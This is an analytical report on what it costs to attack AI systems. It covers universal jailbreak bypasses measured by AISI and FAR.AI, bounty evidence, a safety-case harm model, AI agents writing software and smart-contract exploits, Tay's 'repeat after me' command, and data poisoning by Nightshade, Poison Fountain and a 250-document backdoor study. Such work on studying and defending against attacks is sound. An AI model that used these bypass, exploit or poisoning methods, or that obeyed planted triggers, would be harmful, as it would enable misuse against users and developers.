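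Collecting millions more ratings therefore makes an attack more expensive if the attacker wants to change something that many honest users also rate, such as the chatbot's general style, but it may not if the target is an obscure claim. For obscure claims, the developer would do better to limit how many ratings one person can give on a single subject. If it counted at most five ratings per account, the 200 ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment would take 40 accounts. At $1 each, these would add only $40 to the attacker's costs, so the limit would do little unless accounts were harder to get, for instance because each needed its own phone number.

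## Tests of how much it costs to get round AI safeguards

The cost of defeating a model's safeguards depends on how long someone has to search for a method that works, whereas the cost of rigging a leaderboard follows fairly directly from the price of accounts and votes. Most of the evidence on safeguards therefore comes from professional testers who play the attacker.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. It measures how long its staff take to find a universal bypass. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they found one in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

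### Ten minutes or seven hours

An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards of one leading model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat those of another released six months later. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else. The expert used an already public flaw in the 10-minute attack but had to invent a new method for the longer one.

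If an expert's time costs $100 an hour (an invented figure), the cost of developing an attack rose from about $17 to $700. The higher cost would deter someone who expected to gain $200 but not someone who expected to gain $2,000. The hourly rate doesn't include the years the expert spent learning the skill, and the institute thinks a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

The comparison covers only two models, so it does not show that safeguards in general are getting 40 times stronger every six months. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's testing team, put the time needed to get round safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably harder to defeat. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the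 variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences.

Newer tests have taken about as long. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the institute had found universal bypasses for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find more.

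An outsider would probably need more hours than the testers did, because OpenAI gave the testers information that real attackers don't get. The testers could read the exact wording of its rules, follow the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, and see immediately which messages its filters had flagged.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about $700,000 worth at an assumed $1 an hour, to search automatically for universal bypasses. The best bypass this search found completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and none after OpenAI improved the defences. Meanwhile, human experts were finding bypasses in hours. An expensive search that finds no working bypass therefore doesn't establish the minimum cost of an attack, because an attacker may know a cheaper way to search.

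In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust. Elsewhere OpenAI reported that, in its tests of attacks seeking help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed once with Astra, instead of 2.4 with Sol. The extra attempts would hardly matter at a few cents each, but they would matter much more if repeated refusals got the attacker's account banned.

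### The cheapest adequate model

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models for the American nonprofit FAR.AI. They estimated that finding a universal bypass would cost about $58 for one model and $278 for another, and they found none for the other two. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that someone refused by one model will probably try several. An attacker therefore needs to pay only for the cheapest bypass of a model that is good enough for the job. If a developer raises the cost of defeating its own model from $700 to $70,000, that will not stop someone who can get equally good help from another model for $58.

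If the cheaper model is less useful, however, strong safeguards can reduce harm even when they deter nobody. Suppose an attacker would gain $10,000 from a successful attack. The best model gives a 50% chance of success and its safeguards cost $3,000 to defeat, so the expected profit is $2,000. A weaker model gives a 20% chance and costs $50 to defeat, so the expected profit is $1,950. If the best model's developer strengthens its safeguards so that they cost $4,000 to defeat, the attacker switches to the weaker model. This lowers the attacker's expected profit by only $50, but it cuts the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 20%.

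This protection shrinks as the weaker models improve. Open-weight models are the hardest to defend because anyone can download and run them, cheaply remove their trained refusals and switch off any filters. Davies estimated that they are 15 times easier to defeat than closed models, which run only on the developer's computers.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. In a later comparison of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Even if getting round the best closed model's safeguards is expensive, attackers may have to wait only a few months for an open model that can do the same job. The institute still thinks the delay is valuable because it gives defenders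 time to prepare.

### Bounties as evidence of price

Some developers offer a bounty to anyone who reports a way past their safeguards. If someone claims a $10,000 bounty, that suggests the search cost no more than about $10,000, because they thought it worth attempting for that reward. However, they may have been lucky or have enjoyed the challenge enough to work for less than the usual rate.

A $10,000 bounty can go unclaimed even if a bypass costs less than $10,000. Few skilled people may have tried, or the rules may have excluded them. Someone may also have found a bypass but kept it to use, or to sell to a criminal for more than the bounty.

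What we can learn from an unclaimed bounty depends on how many hours people spent trying to claim it, not on the size of the reward. Suppose searchers have a constant chance of finding a bypass in each hour of work. If they find nothing in 300 hours, we can be 95% confident that a bypass takes at least 100 hours on average, which is $10,000 at $100 an hour. If they give up after 30 hours, the minimum is only ten hours, or $1,000, even if the bounty is $1 million. The calculation applies only to attackers who search the same way and are no more skilled.

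FAR.AI's testers found no bypass for two models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for Sol would probably cost more than $14,000. That minimum assumes the attacker uses FAR.AI's own tools, and the testers warn that their figures are not market prices. The institute's experts had found bypasses for GPT-5.6 within hours, but they had inside information and were working before OpenAI made its final repairs.

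A bounty's rules also affect how to interpret its results. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, mention an Anthropic programme that let participants submit wrong answers without penalty. A real attacker who followed wrong instructions might lose weeks of work. Lenient rules make a bounty easier to claim, so if nobody claims it, that is somewhat better evidence that the safeguards are strong. Clymer and colleagues also recommend against using testers who own shares in the developer, since they would profit from a successful launch.

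They treat bounties as a safeguard as well as a test. Their hypothetical developer pays for reported bypasses, and also buys bypasses on the black market whenever the price drops below what a novice attacker might conceivably pay. The seller can still sell copies to others, so buying a bypass helps only if the developer then blocks it.

### Turning hours into expected harm

A developer can't judge whether its model is safe to release just from knowing that a bypass takes seven hours. Clymer and colleagues tried to connect the two with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. They consider novices who have less than $30,000 and work on a harmful project for more than two weeks.

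The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many answers they obtain over time. Banning the testers' accounts would slow the experiment, so the developer instead adds the time they would have lost to bans, which it estimates with a separate test of how hard it is to open a new account. This gives an estimate of E(r), the time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

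The next step is to estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent, both without AI and with an assistant that has no safeguards. Safeguards delay this progress without changing its order:

chance of success after (r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q without them

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per week when unhindered, so r requests would normally take r/Q weeks.

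Experts also estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how much harm a success causes, and how long people are willing to keep trying. Together these give

expected harm = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

where the average takes account of how long different people persist. The developer calculates this with its safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, apparently a misprint.)

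Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people a year attempt a project and one in ten of those who finish it causes $10 million of harm. The project takes 40 weeks without AI, or 10 weeks with an assistant that answers every question. Fifty people would give up after five weeks, 30 after 15 weeks, 15 after 30 weeks and the last five after 60 weeks.

During the 10 weeks, each person needs answers to 50 requests, one per working day. If the developer closes every bypass within a day, each request requires a new bypass. Finding one takes a day, close to the seven hours the institute's expert needed. The safeguards therefore add 50 working days, extending the project from 10 weeks to 20.

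| Situation | Weeks to finish | People who finish | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 5 | $5 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 50 | $50 million | $45 million |
| New bypass for each request, one day each | 20 | 20 | $20 million | $15 million |
| New bypass for each request, 2.5 days each | 35 | 5 | $5 million | $0 |
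| One universal bypass that keeps working | About 10 | 50 | $50 million | $45 million |

The bypasses in the third and last rows are equally difficult. If the developer closes each one promptly, the day's work needed for every new bypass keeps 30 people from finishing. But if one bypass keeps working, the attacker does that work only once and the safeguards achieve almost nothing. Most tests measure the time needed to find the first bypass, but the speed of repair can matter more.

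### Where the attackers give up

The safeguards in this example reduce harm only because people run out of patience. Majumdar and Chavan's game has a single deterrence threshold at which the attacker stays away, whereas here each extra delay can make a few more people give up. Because the formulas don't include the attacker's gain, the model is more flexible than one based on profit. It can represent an ideologically motivated attacker as someone prepared to spend a very long time, but using it this way requires an estimate of how many such people there are.

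Small errors in that estimate can matter a lot. In the fourth row, the project takes 35 weeks and the assistant adds no harm. If the 15 people assumed to give up after 30 weeks persisted for 36, they would finish, and the assistant would add $15 million of expected harm a year. The five most persistent people don't affect this figure because they would finish without AI.

The example also leaves out other AI models. Suppose a rival assistant's safeguards take almost no time to evade, and people can finish the project with it in 14 weeks. Attackers would use the rival instead of spending 20 weeks with the better-defended assistant. Fifty attackers would finish, and the expected harm would be $50 million a year. The developer of the better-defended assistant could truthfully say that its product added nothing to that total.

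Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can compensate by choosing sufficiently cautious figures. For example, they assume that the number of attempts stays fixed even after someone publishes a universal bypass. If publication attracted another 100 people, the expected harm in the last row would double to $100 million. The model also measures attackers' time, so its estimates would be too low for anyone who could automate the search.

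The developer keeps testing its safeguards after release and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal bypass appeared, because attackers still had weeks of work to do. The method does not suit harms that someone could cause in a few days, or attacks that need only a few answers. If each bypass took a day, safeguards would delay an attack that needed two answers by only two days.

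### From a bypass to actual harm

Someone who gets past a safeguard still has to put the model's answer into practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much difference AI makes at this stage. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were switched off, so participants did not have to spend time getting past them.

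Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants found the models useful for step-by-step instructions but often received wrong DNA sequences and wrong advice about materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

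The trial also gives a reason to be cautious about the expert estimates in Clymer and colleagues' model. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both the success rates and the benefit of AI.

AI has helped novices more with work on paper or on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The UK institute found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, compared with people using only the internet. It also reports that novices who used AI more in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells.

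Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and split the process into separate tasks, so an attacker working alone would face more obstacles. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and models have improved a great deal since the trial, which used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

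Turning a bypass into harm may also take much less work in hacking, because the model can do some of it itself. Some of the institute's bypasses for GPT-5.6 let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, which require no laboratory or manual skill.

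## Experiments with AI agents as cheap attackers

When an AI agent finds a flaw and writes the program to exploit it, the attacker pays for computing instead of skilled labour. The profit constraint still holds, but it rules out fewer attacks as computing gets cheaper. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that this would change which targets criminals attack. They used a simple model of an attacker who wants money:

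value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

### When small targets start to pay

Suppose an attacker can make 10 cents from each user of a vulnerable program (all figures in this example are invented). A program with 10 million users would bring in $1 million, enough to justify an exploit that costs $500,000. A program with 10,000 users would bring in only $1,000. Its flaws are probably easier to find, but Carlini and colleagues note that costs do not fall as fast as the number of users. If the exploit costs $5,000, the attacker would lose $4,000 and so leaves the program alone. If an AI agent can do the same work for $100, the attacker makes $900. The agent lowers the number of users needed to break even from 50,000 to 1,000.

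Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, look for security flaws in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Scanning all the code cost $270, and the model reported flaws in 54 of the extensions. The researchers checked the reports by hand and confirmed 19, including three serious flaws. One extension took instructions from a web address whose registration had expired, so an attacker could have registered the address and sent instructions to every user's copy of the extension.

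Computing cost $90 per serious flaw, but checking the reports may have cost more. If each report took an expert half an hour at $100 an hour, the total would rise to $990 per serious flaw, and an attacker would have to make about a dollar from every user to break even. Carlini and colleagues thought such attacks were not yet profitable, but they expected the cost of checking to fall almost to zero once models could test their own exploits.

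Cheap AI could also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware criminals treat every victim alike because they cannot afford to read each person's files and work out what that person would pay most to protect. In Herley's terms, tailoring the threat to each victim is a non-scalable attack, and AI might make it scalable.

To test this, Carlini and colleagues searched for passwords in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords, with a precision of just under 70%. A language model cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with a precision above 95%. The researchers estimated that the extra passwords would justify the extra cost if each was worth more than 40 cents.

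They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague, which a search for keywords or number patterns would not reliably find. Processing all 150 mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars, so a blackmailer would have needed to get that much from this one victim to break even. But prices were falling quickly, and one small model was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 had been, at less than a hundredth of the price. A similar fall would bring the cost of searching for blackmail material down to tens of dollars.

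Getting the money out may remain difficult. In another test, a model entered a $500 transfer on a real bank's website, using about $3 of computing. But the bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients separately, and a thief would still need a money mule to receive the payment.

### Stealing from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money without human approval. Many of these contracts have public code, and a flaw may let an attacker withdraw other people's money directly. Researchers can copy the blockchain, run an exploit on the copy and count the money an attacker would have stolen. This makes the attacker's gain much easier to measure than for most software, where estimates depend on guesses about victims and resale prices.

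In late 2025, in a project for the Anthropic and MATS fellowship programmes, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 smart contracts that real attackers had robbed since 2020. Ten AI models together produced working exploits for 207 of them, worth $550 million in simulation. Some models could have learned about these thefts in training, so the researchers also looked separately at the 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million.

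These totals are revenue. The researchers had chosen contracts they knew to be vulnerable, but a real attacker also has to pay to search contracts that turn out to be safe. To include that cost, Xiao and colleagues ran a second test on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, each for a token with at least $1,000 available for trading. Checking every contract once with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. The model found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, which left an average profit of $109 per exploit after the cost of the whole search.

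In one of the two contracts, a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards credited tokens to whoever ran it. The other let anyone claim fees when the rightful recipient's address was missing. Four days after the AI agent found the second flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

A search breaks even when

share of contracts with a flaw the agent can exploit = cost per scan ÷ average gain per flaw

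Scanning a contract costs $1.22 and exploiting a flaw brings in $1,847, so an attacker needs at least one in about 1,500 contracts to be exploitable to break even. GPT-5 found one exploitable contract in about every 1,425 it scanned, which made it a small profit.

Xiao and colleagues also measured how many tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) successive Claude models needed for a successful exploit. The median fell by 70.2% over four generations. The table shows what would happen if the cost of a scan fell by the same proportion and the agent still found the same two flaws.

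| Cost per scan | Contracts per exploitable one at break-even | Search cost per flaw found | Net profit per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.22 | 1,500 | $1,738 | $109 |
| $0.36 | 5,100 | $518 | $1,329 |

A 70% fall in cost would multiply the profit by 12, because the original profit was small compared with the cost. It would also make it profitable to look for flaws worth only $600. But the 70.2% applies to successful exploits, whereas most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing. The cost of those failures may fall more slowly, and a newer model may cost more per token. On the other hand, an attacker could save money by skipping contracts that look unlikely to be vulnerable, so Xiao and colleagues regard their search cost as a rough upper limit.

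Two flaws are also too few to show that searching is profitable. Even if an attacker found two flaws per search on average, about 41% of searches would turn up one or none by chance, and one flaw of average value would not cover the cost of a search. The $109 also excludes the attacker's time and the cost of laundering the money. All the thefts were simulated, and crime statistics are too imprecise to show how many attackers actually do this.

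Better agents can steal more as well as make attacks cheaper. In simulated attacks on one vulnerable token, GPT-5 stole $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 stole $3.5 million. Opus stole more because it looked for every pool of money that the same flaw exposed. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the value stolen from the more recent contracts. An attacker who searches thousands of contracts may therefore be willing to lose money on most of them for a small chance of a very large theft.

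### Exploit tests and the HAWK attack in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported its results on three tests:

- ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of that software in 21 cases. No other model managed it once with the same tools, though one did so twice with a proprietary setup.
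- ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in widely used software. With two hours for each, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, exploited 15.
- An updated smart contract test contains 12 contracts that attackers robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all of them, for $35 million in simulation. Revenue on this test had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5.

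The models did not have to find a target in any of these tests, and in the first two the researchers also told them where the flaw was. The results therefore do not update the $109 profit figure, but they suggest that writing a new exploit is becoming much easier. Allodi and colleagues thought the cost of doing this held mass attackers back.

Attackers may not need the best model. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), another test on smart contracts, GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on medium-difficulty exploits and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 scored 36.9%, but the gap disappeared on easy ones.

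AI can also make rare expertise cheaper. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is genuine, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the American standards agency, NIST. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics; the model had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it.

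HAWK's designers had published its smallest version as a challenge. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking that version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, and it recovered a key in hours on one server. *Beyond LWE* (2026) estimates that the attack cut the work for the next size from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. That is about four trillion times less, but still far too much for any computer. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of HAWK's efficiency advantage. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records that HAWK left the competition the day after Anthropic published the attack.

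Nobody was using HAWK, so a thief could not have made any money from this discovery. The $100,000 also covers only a search that succeeded, and an attacker would have to count the cost of similar searches that found nothing. Still, the case suggests that someone without specialist training can now buy a kind of work that used to require a leading expert.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI agents too. Xiao and colleagues published their test partly to let developers check contracts before release, and Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws in their own software. If attackers and defenders improve equally, whichever side already had the advantage might keep it.

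Majumdar and Chavan's deterrence threshold partly supports this, because it rises in proportion to the attacker's search speed. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws, the threshold rises tenfold, but so does m, the rate at which the defender finds and fixes flaws, and the two changes cancel out. In the earlier worked example, the attacker would still spend $250 and win half the races. Deterrence then depends on how fast the defender makes repairs and how much attackers pay for effort.

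If that price also falls tenfold, the defender must find flaws another ten times faster to reach the threshold. If testing also becomes ten times cheaper, the total cost of deterrence and the condition for it being worthwhile stay about the same. But this helps only defenders who buy the extra testing. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in Chrome extensions to the developers, only one replied.

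The cancellation applies to one flaw at a time. Suppose that in the worked example a new flaw appears as soon as the last one is closed. At the original search speed, each race takes two days on average, and the attacker wins half of them and keeps access for a day each time, so the system is compromised about 20% of the time. If both sides search ten times faster, a race takes under five hours on average, but repairs still take a day, so the system is compromised about 71% of the time. Cutting repairs to six hours would deter the attacker altogether at either search speed.

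A more practical problem is that m depends on the time needed to fix a flaw as well as to find it. If finding takes four days and fixing takes 14, finding flaws ten times faster reduces the total from 18 days to 14.4, so m rises by only 25%. An attacker doesn't have to write a patch, so it gets the full tenfold speedup. With the other figures unchanged, the attacker's chance of winning would rise from about 76% to 92%.

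Two weeks is a realistic time to patch a serious flaw. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on its work with partners, gives it as the average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. Some volunteer maintainers of open-source software had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the totals for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

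Some projects may have fixed flaws without announcing it, and many of the reports were recent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches odd and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. But *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) would predict a growing backlog. It models repairs as a queue in which a large number of reports also makes it harder for staff to pick out the urgent ones, so finding flaws faster can delay the most important repairs.

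Organisations that fix their own code do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and companies using another Anthropic model patched over 2,100 in three weeks. Software that depends on a few volunteers is harder to protect, even if AI can find all its flaws.

Whether searching for flaws is profitable also depends on how the searcher is paid. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, studied an AI agent that attackers or defenders could use to search smart contracts for flaws. If one contract in a thousand was vulnerable, attackers could profit from flaws worth $6,000, but defenders needed flaws worth $60,000. Paying defenders bounties equal to a tenth of the money at risk would produce a gap of that size. A contract's owner, who stands to lose all of that money, should be willing to pay as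 much for the search as a thief would.

A defender who used the strongest model and began searching as soon as a flaw appeared had about a 47% chance of finding it before the real theft. If the defender started a week later, the chance fell to 21%. Most of these thefts happened before attackers had comparable AI agents, so defenders may now have less time.

### From software to safeguards and rewards

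The break-even formula also applies to a misuse filter if an attacker can automate the attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $1.22 and a bypass is worth $1,847, as in the smart contract study. The attacker profits on average if more than one attempt in about 1,500 succeeds, so the filter has to stop over 99.93% of attempts to prevent a profit. If attempts become 70% cheaper, it has to stop 99.98%. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the developer does not ban the attacker's accounts. Bans would add a cost that cheaper computing does not reduce.

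The same limit applies to fake votes and ratings. An AI agent can write thousands of plausible questions for a leaderboard, but the attacker still has to pay for accounts, which may not get cheaper as AI does. Cheap agents therefore threaten defences that rely on attacks being hard to find more than those that rely on attackers needing something scarce, such as accounts.

Agents also learn fastest when they can tell at once whether an attack has worked. An agent attacking a smart contract can see right away whether the contract paid out. An agent attacking a chatbot can see whether it got an answer, but often cannot tell whether dangerous technical instructions are correct. An agent supplying false ratings may not find out whether they worked until the developer trains a new model.

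Repairs differ more. A company that runs its own chatbot does not have to wait for customers to install a patch. But Majumdar and Chavan warn that blocking one harmful prompt may leave reworded versions that still work, and that later training can undo a fix. A developer therefore has to retest old attacks after each update. It must also test harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would pass any test that included only attacks.

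The number of testing rounds needed to close all of a model's weaknesses depends heavily on how far each repair generalises. Suppose a model has 1,000 weaknesses in ten families of 100, and each round tests one of the 1,000 at random. If a repair closes only the weakness the test found, Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an average of about 7,500 rounds to close them all. If each repair closes a whole family, the average is about 29. Testing ten times faster would help much less than closing a whole family with each repair.

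Repairing a corrupted reward signal may take longer than repairing a filter. A leaderboard's operators can delete fake votes and recalculate the ranking, but a developer who has already trained a chatbot on false ratings must either find and remove them and train it again, or return to an earlier version and lose whatever else the chatbot has learned since. AI may help find the false ratings sooner, but the faulty chatbot stays in use until the developer replaces it.

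## Cases of attackers who were not seeking profit

Some of the best-known attacks on AI systems earned the attackers nothing. Profit cannot explain why these people started or stopped, so any limit on the damage had to come from other factors, such as their budget, skill or how long they stayed interested.

### Tay and the undocumented command

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within 16 hours it had posted over 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. People often say that hostile users corrupted Tay because it learned from them, which would make it an early example of a poisoned reward signal.

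There is little evidence for that version. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from posts on Twitter and the message board 4chan, where the first thread about Tay began at 11:00. For almost six hours users baited the bot more or less at random, which amused them but did little damage. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger at first wrote that Tay had absorbed the planted phrases and reused them, but withdrew this after finding no evidence for it. Some of the offensive tweets had another origin, but users seem mostly to have got round Tay's safeguards without changing what it had learned.

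The command worked like a universal bypass for Tay. Not knowing it held users back until 16:50, when a crowd found it after almost six hours. From then on, anyone could use it by typing a sentence, without a budget, and only Microsoft could stop them, by switching the bot off. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Microsoft wrote that it had built in a lot of filtering and stress-tested Tay before launch. Microsoft abandoned the product and was publicly embarrassed, and those losses are hard to price.

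A columnist in Prospect guessed that most of the users who attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay were "pure trolls" with no political cause. That guess may understate the political motives of users from 4chan's politics board. Either way, the attackers were probably loss-seeking, since they found the attack funnier the more it embarrassed Microsoft.

Hostile users can corrupt a bot that learns from them. A developer quoted on Exploring Possibility Space said his chatbot suddenly became racist a day or two after launch, and he traced the change to one vitriolic person. He left it running, and months later it had mostly recovered.

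### Nightshade and the price of scraping

Nightshade is a free program that alters pictures so that they look much the same to people but mislead image generators trained on them. In a University of Chicago podcast, Ben Zhao, one of its makers, gave the example of a photograph of a cow that a model identifies as a 1960s car. If a model trains on enough such pictures, someone who asks it for a cowboy on a cow may get a cowboy on the bonnet of a car.

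In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) needed fewer than 100 altered images to control what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew for a chosen word. Earlier poisoning attacks had typically needed close to 20% of the training data. So few images are enough because a training set of billions may include only a few thousand for any one word. As in the experiments on users' ratings, a model's protection depends on the honest data it has on the same subject.

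The artists who use Nightshade want AI companies to pay for their work or leave it alone. MediaNama (2024) quotes the aim of Nightshade's developers as "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", and Heather Zheng, Zhao's colleague, said in the podcast that paying artists should become cheaper than removing the poison. The AI company's loss is therefore a threat, and the artists do best if they never have to carry it out. They are applying the profit constraint themselves, by treating the AI company as a thief and trying to make the theft unprofitable.

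Nightshade may not add enough to the cost of using scraped images to make licensing the cheaper choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer wants a billion images and a licence costs 10 cents each, or $100 million in total. If software can screen scraped images for tampering at a hundredth of a cent each, screening them all costs $100,000. Unless many poisoned images slipped through, screening would have to become about 1,000 times as expensive before licensing was cheaper. Nightshade's developers warned that AI companies would probably find ways round it. Still, a company that detects and discards altered images has done part of what the artists wanted.

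There was plenty of early interest in Nightshade, according to the headline of the University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). The download count does not show how many altered images ended up in training data, or whether any commercial generator got worse. Zhao said that most artists would never hear of Glaze, the team's earlier tool for disguising an artist's style, and that many lacked the computing power to run it. Those limits presumably apply to Nightshade too, but it needs only a small share of artists to take part.

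### Poison Fountain and the rabies hoax

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, is the clearest case here of a campaign meant to cause losses. The people behind it want to damage AI models, and a licence fee would not satisfy them. They supply corrupted text for website owners to feed to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI training. According to a source of the technology news site The Register, whose claim Futurism repeats, the project's members work for major American AI companies.

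Corrupted programming examples have to compete with an enormous amount of working code, so the plan may need more poisoned documents than an earlier study suggests. In that study, UK AISI (the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute needed only about 250 documents to plant a backdoor, a phrase that triggers bad behaviour, in models of very different sizes. But hardly any accurate text contradicts an invented trigger phrase, just as hardly any contradicts an invented animal.

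Nobody has published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effects. Outsiders don't know how many websites take part or how much of the text developers filter out, so it may have done almost no damage.

The volunteers do have costs. Docs.rs' *miasma 0.2.7* documents a program, unaffiliated with the project, that passes Poison Fountain's text to crawlers. One of its settings compresses every reply, partly to cut the owner's bandwidth bill. Slides presented at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, show how much traffic a volunteer might attract. The presenters built a website for a fictitious company, with practically endless pages, and put no limit on crawlers. It served a billion requests in five months, or about 77 a second, and at one point the crawler for Qwen, a family of Chinese models, overwhelmed the server.

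If each page were 10 kilobytes and bandwidth cost 9 cents a gigabyte (both figures are invented), serving a billion pages would cost about $900. A committed hobbyist could afford that, so the server would probably fail before the hobbyist ran out of money. A crawler's visit also doesn't mean that a model ever trains on the page. Five crawlers made over three-quarters of the requests, so a handful of developers could have cut off most of the traffic by having their crawlers skip the site.

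Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group founded in the same month, post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. They have had one visible success. According to *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide), an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo gave users that false answer in June 2026, when the group had about 45,000 subscribers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited an article on a site called WKNA49, which had published the joke as news. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" its feature, and it corrected the answer.

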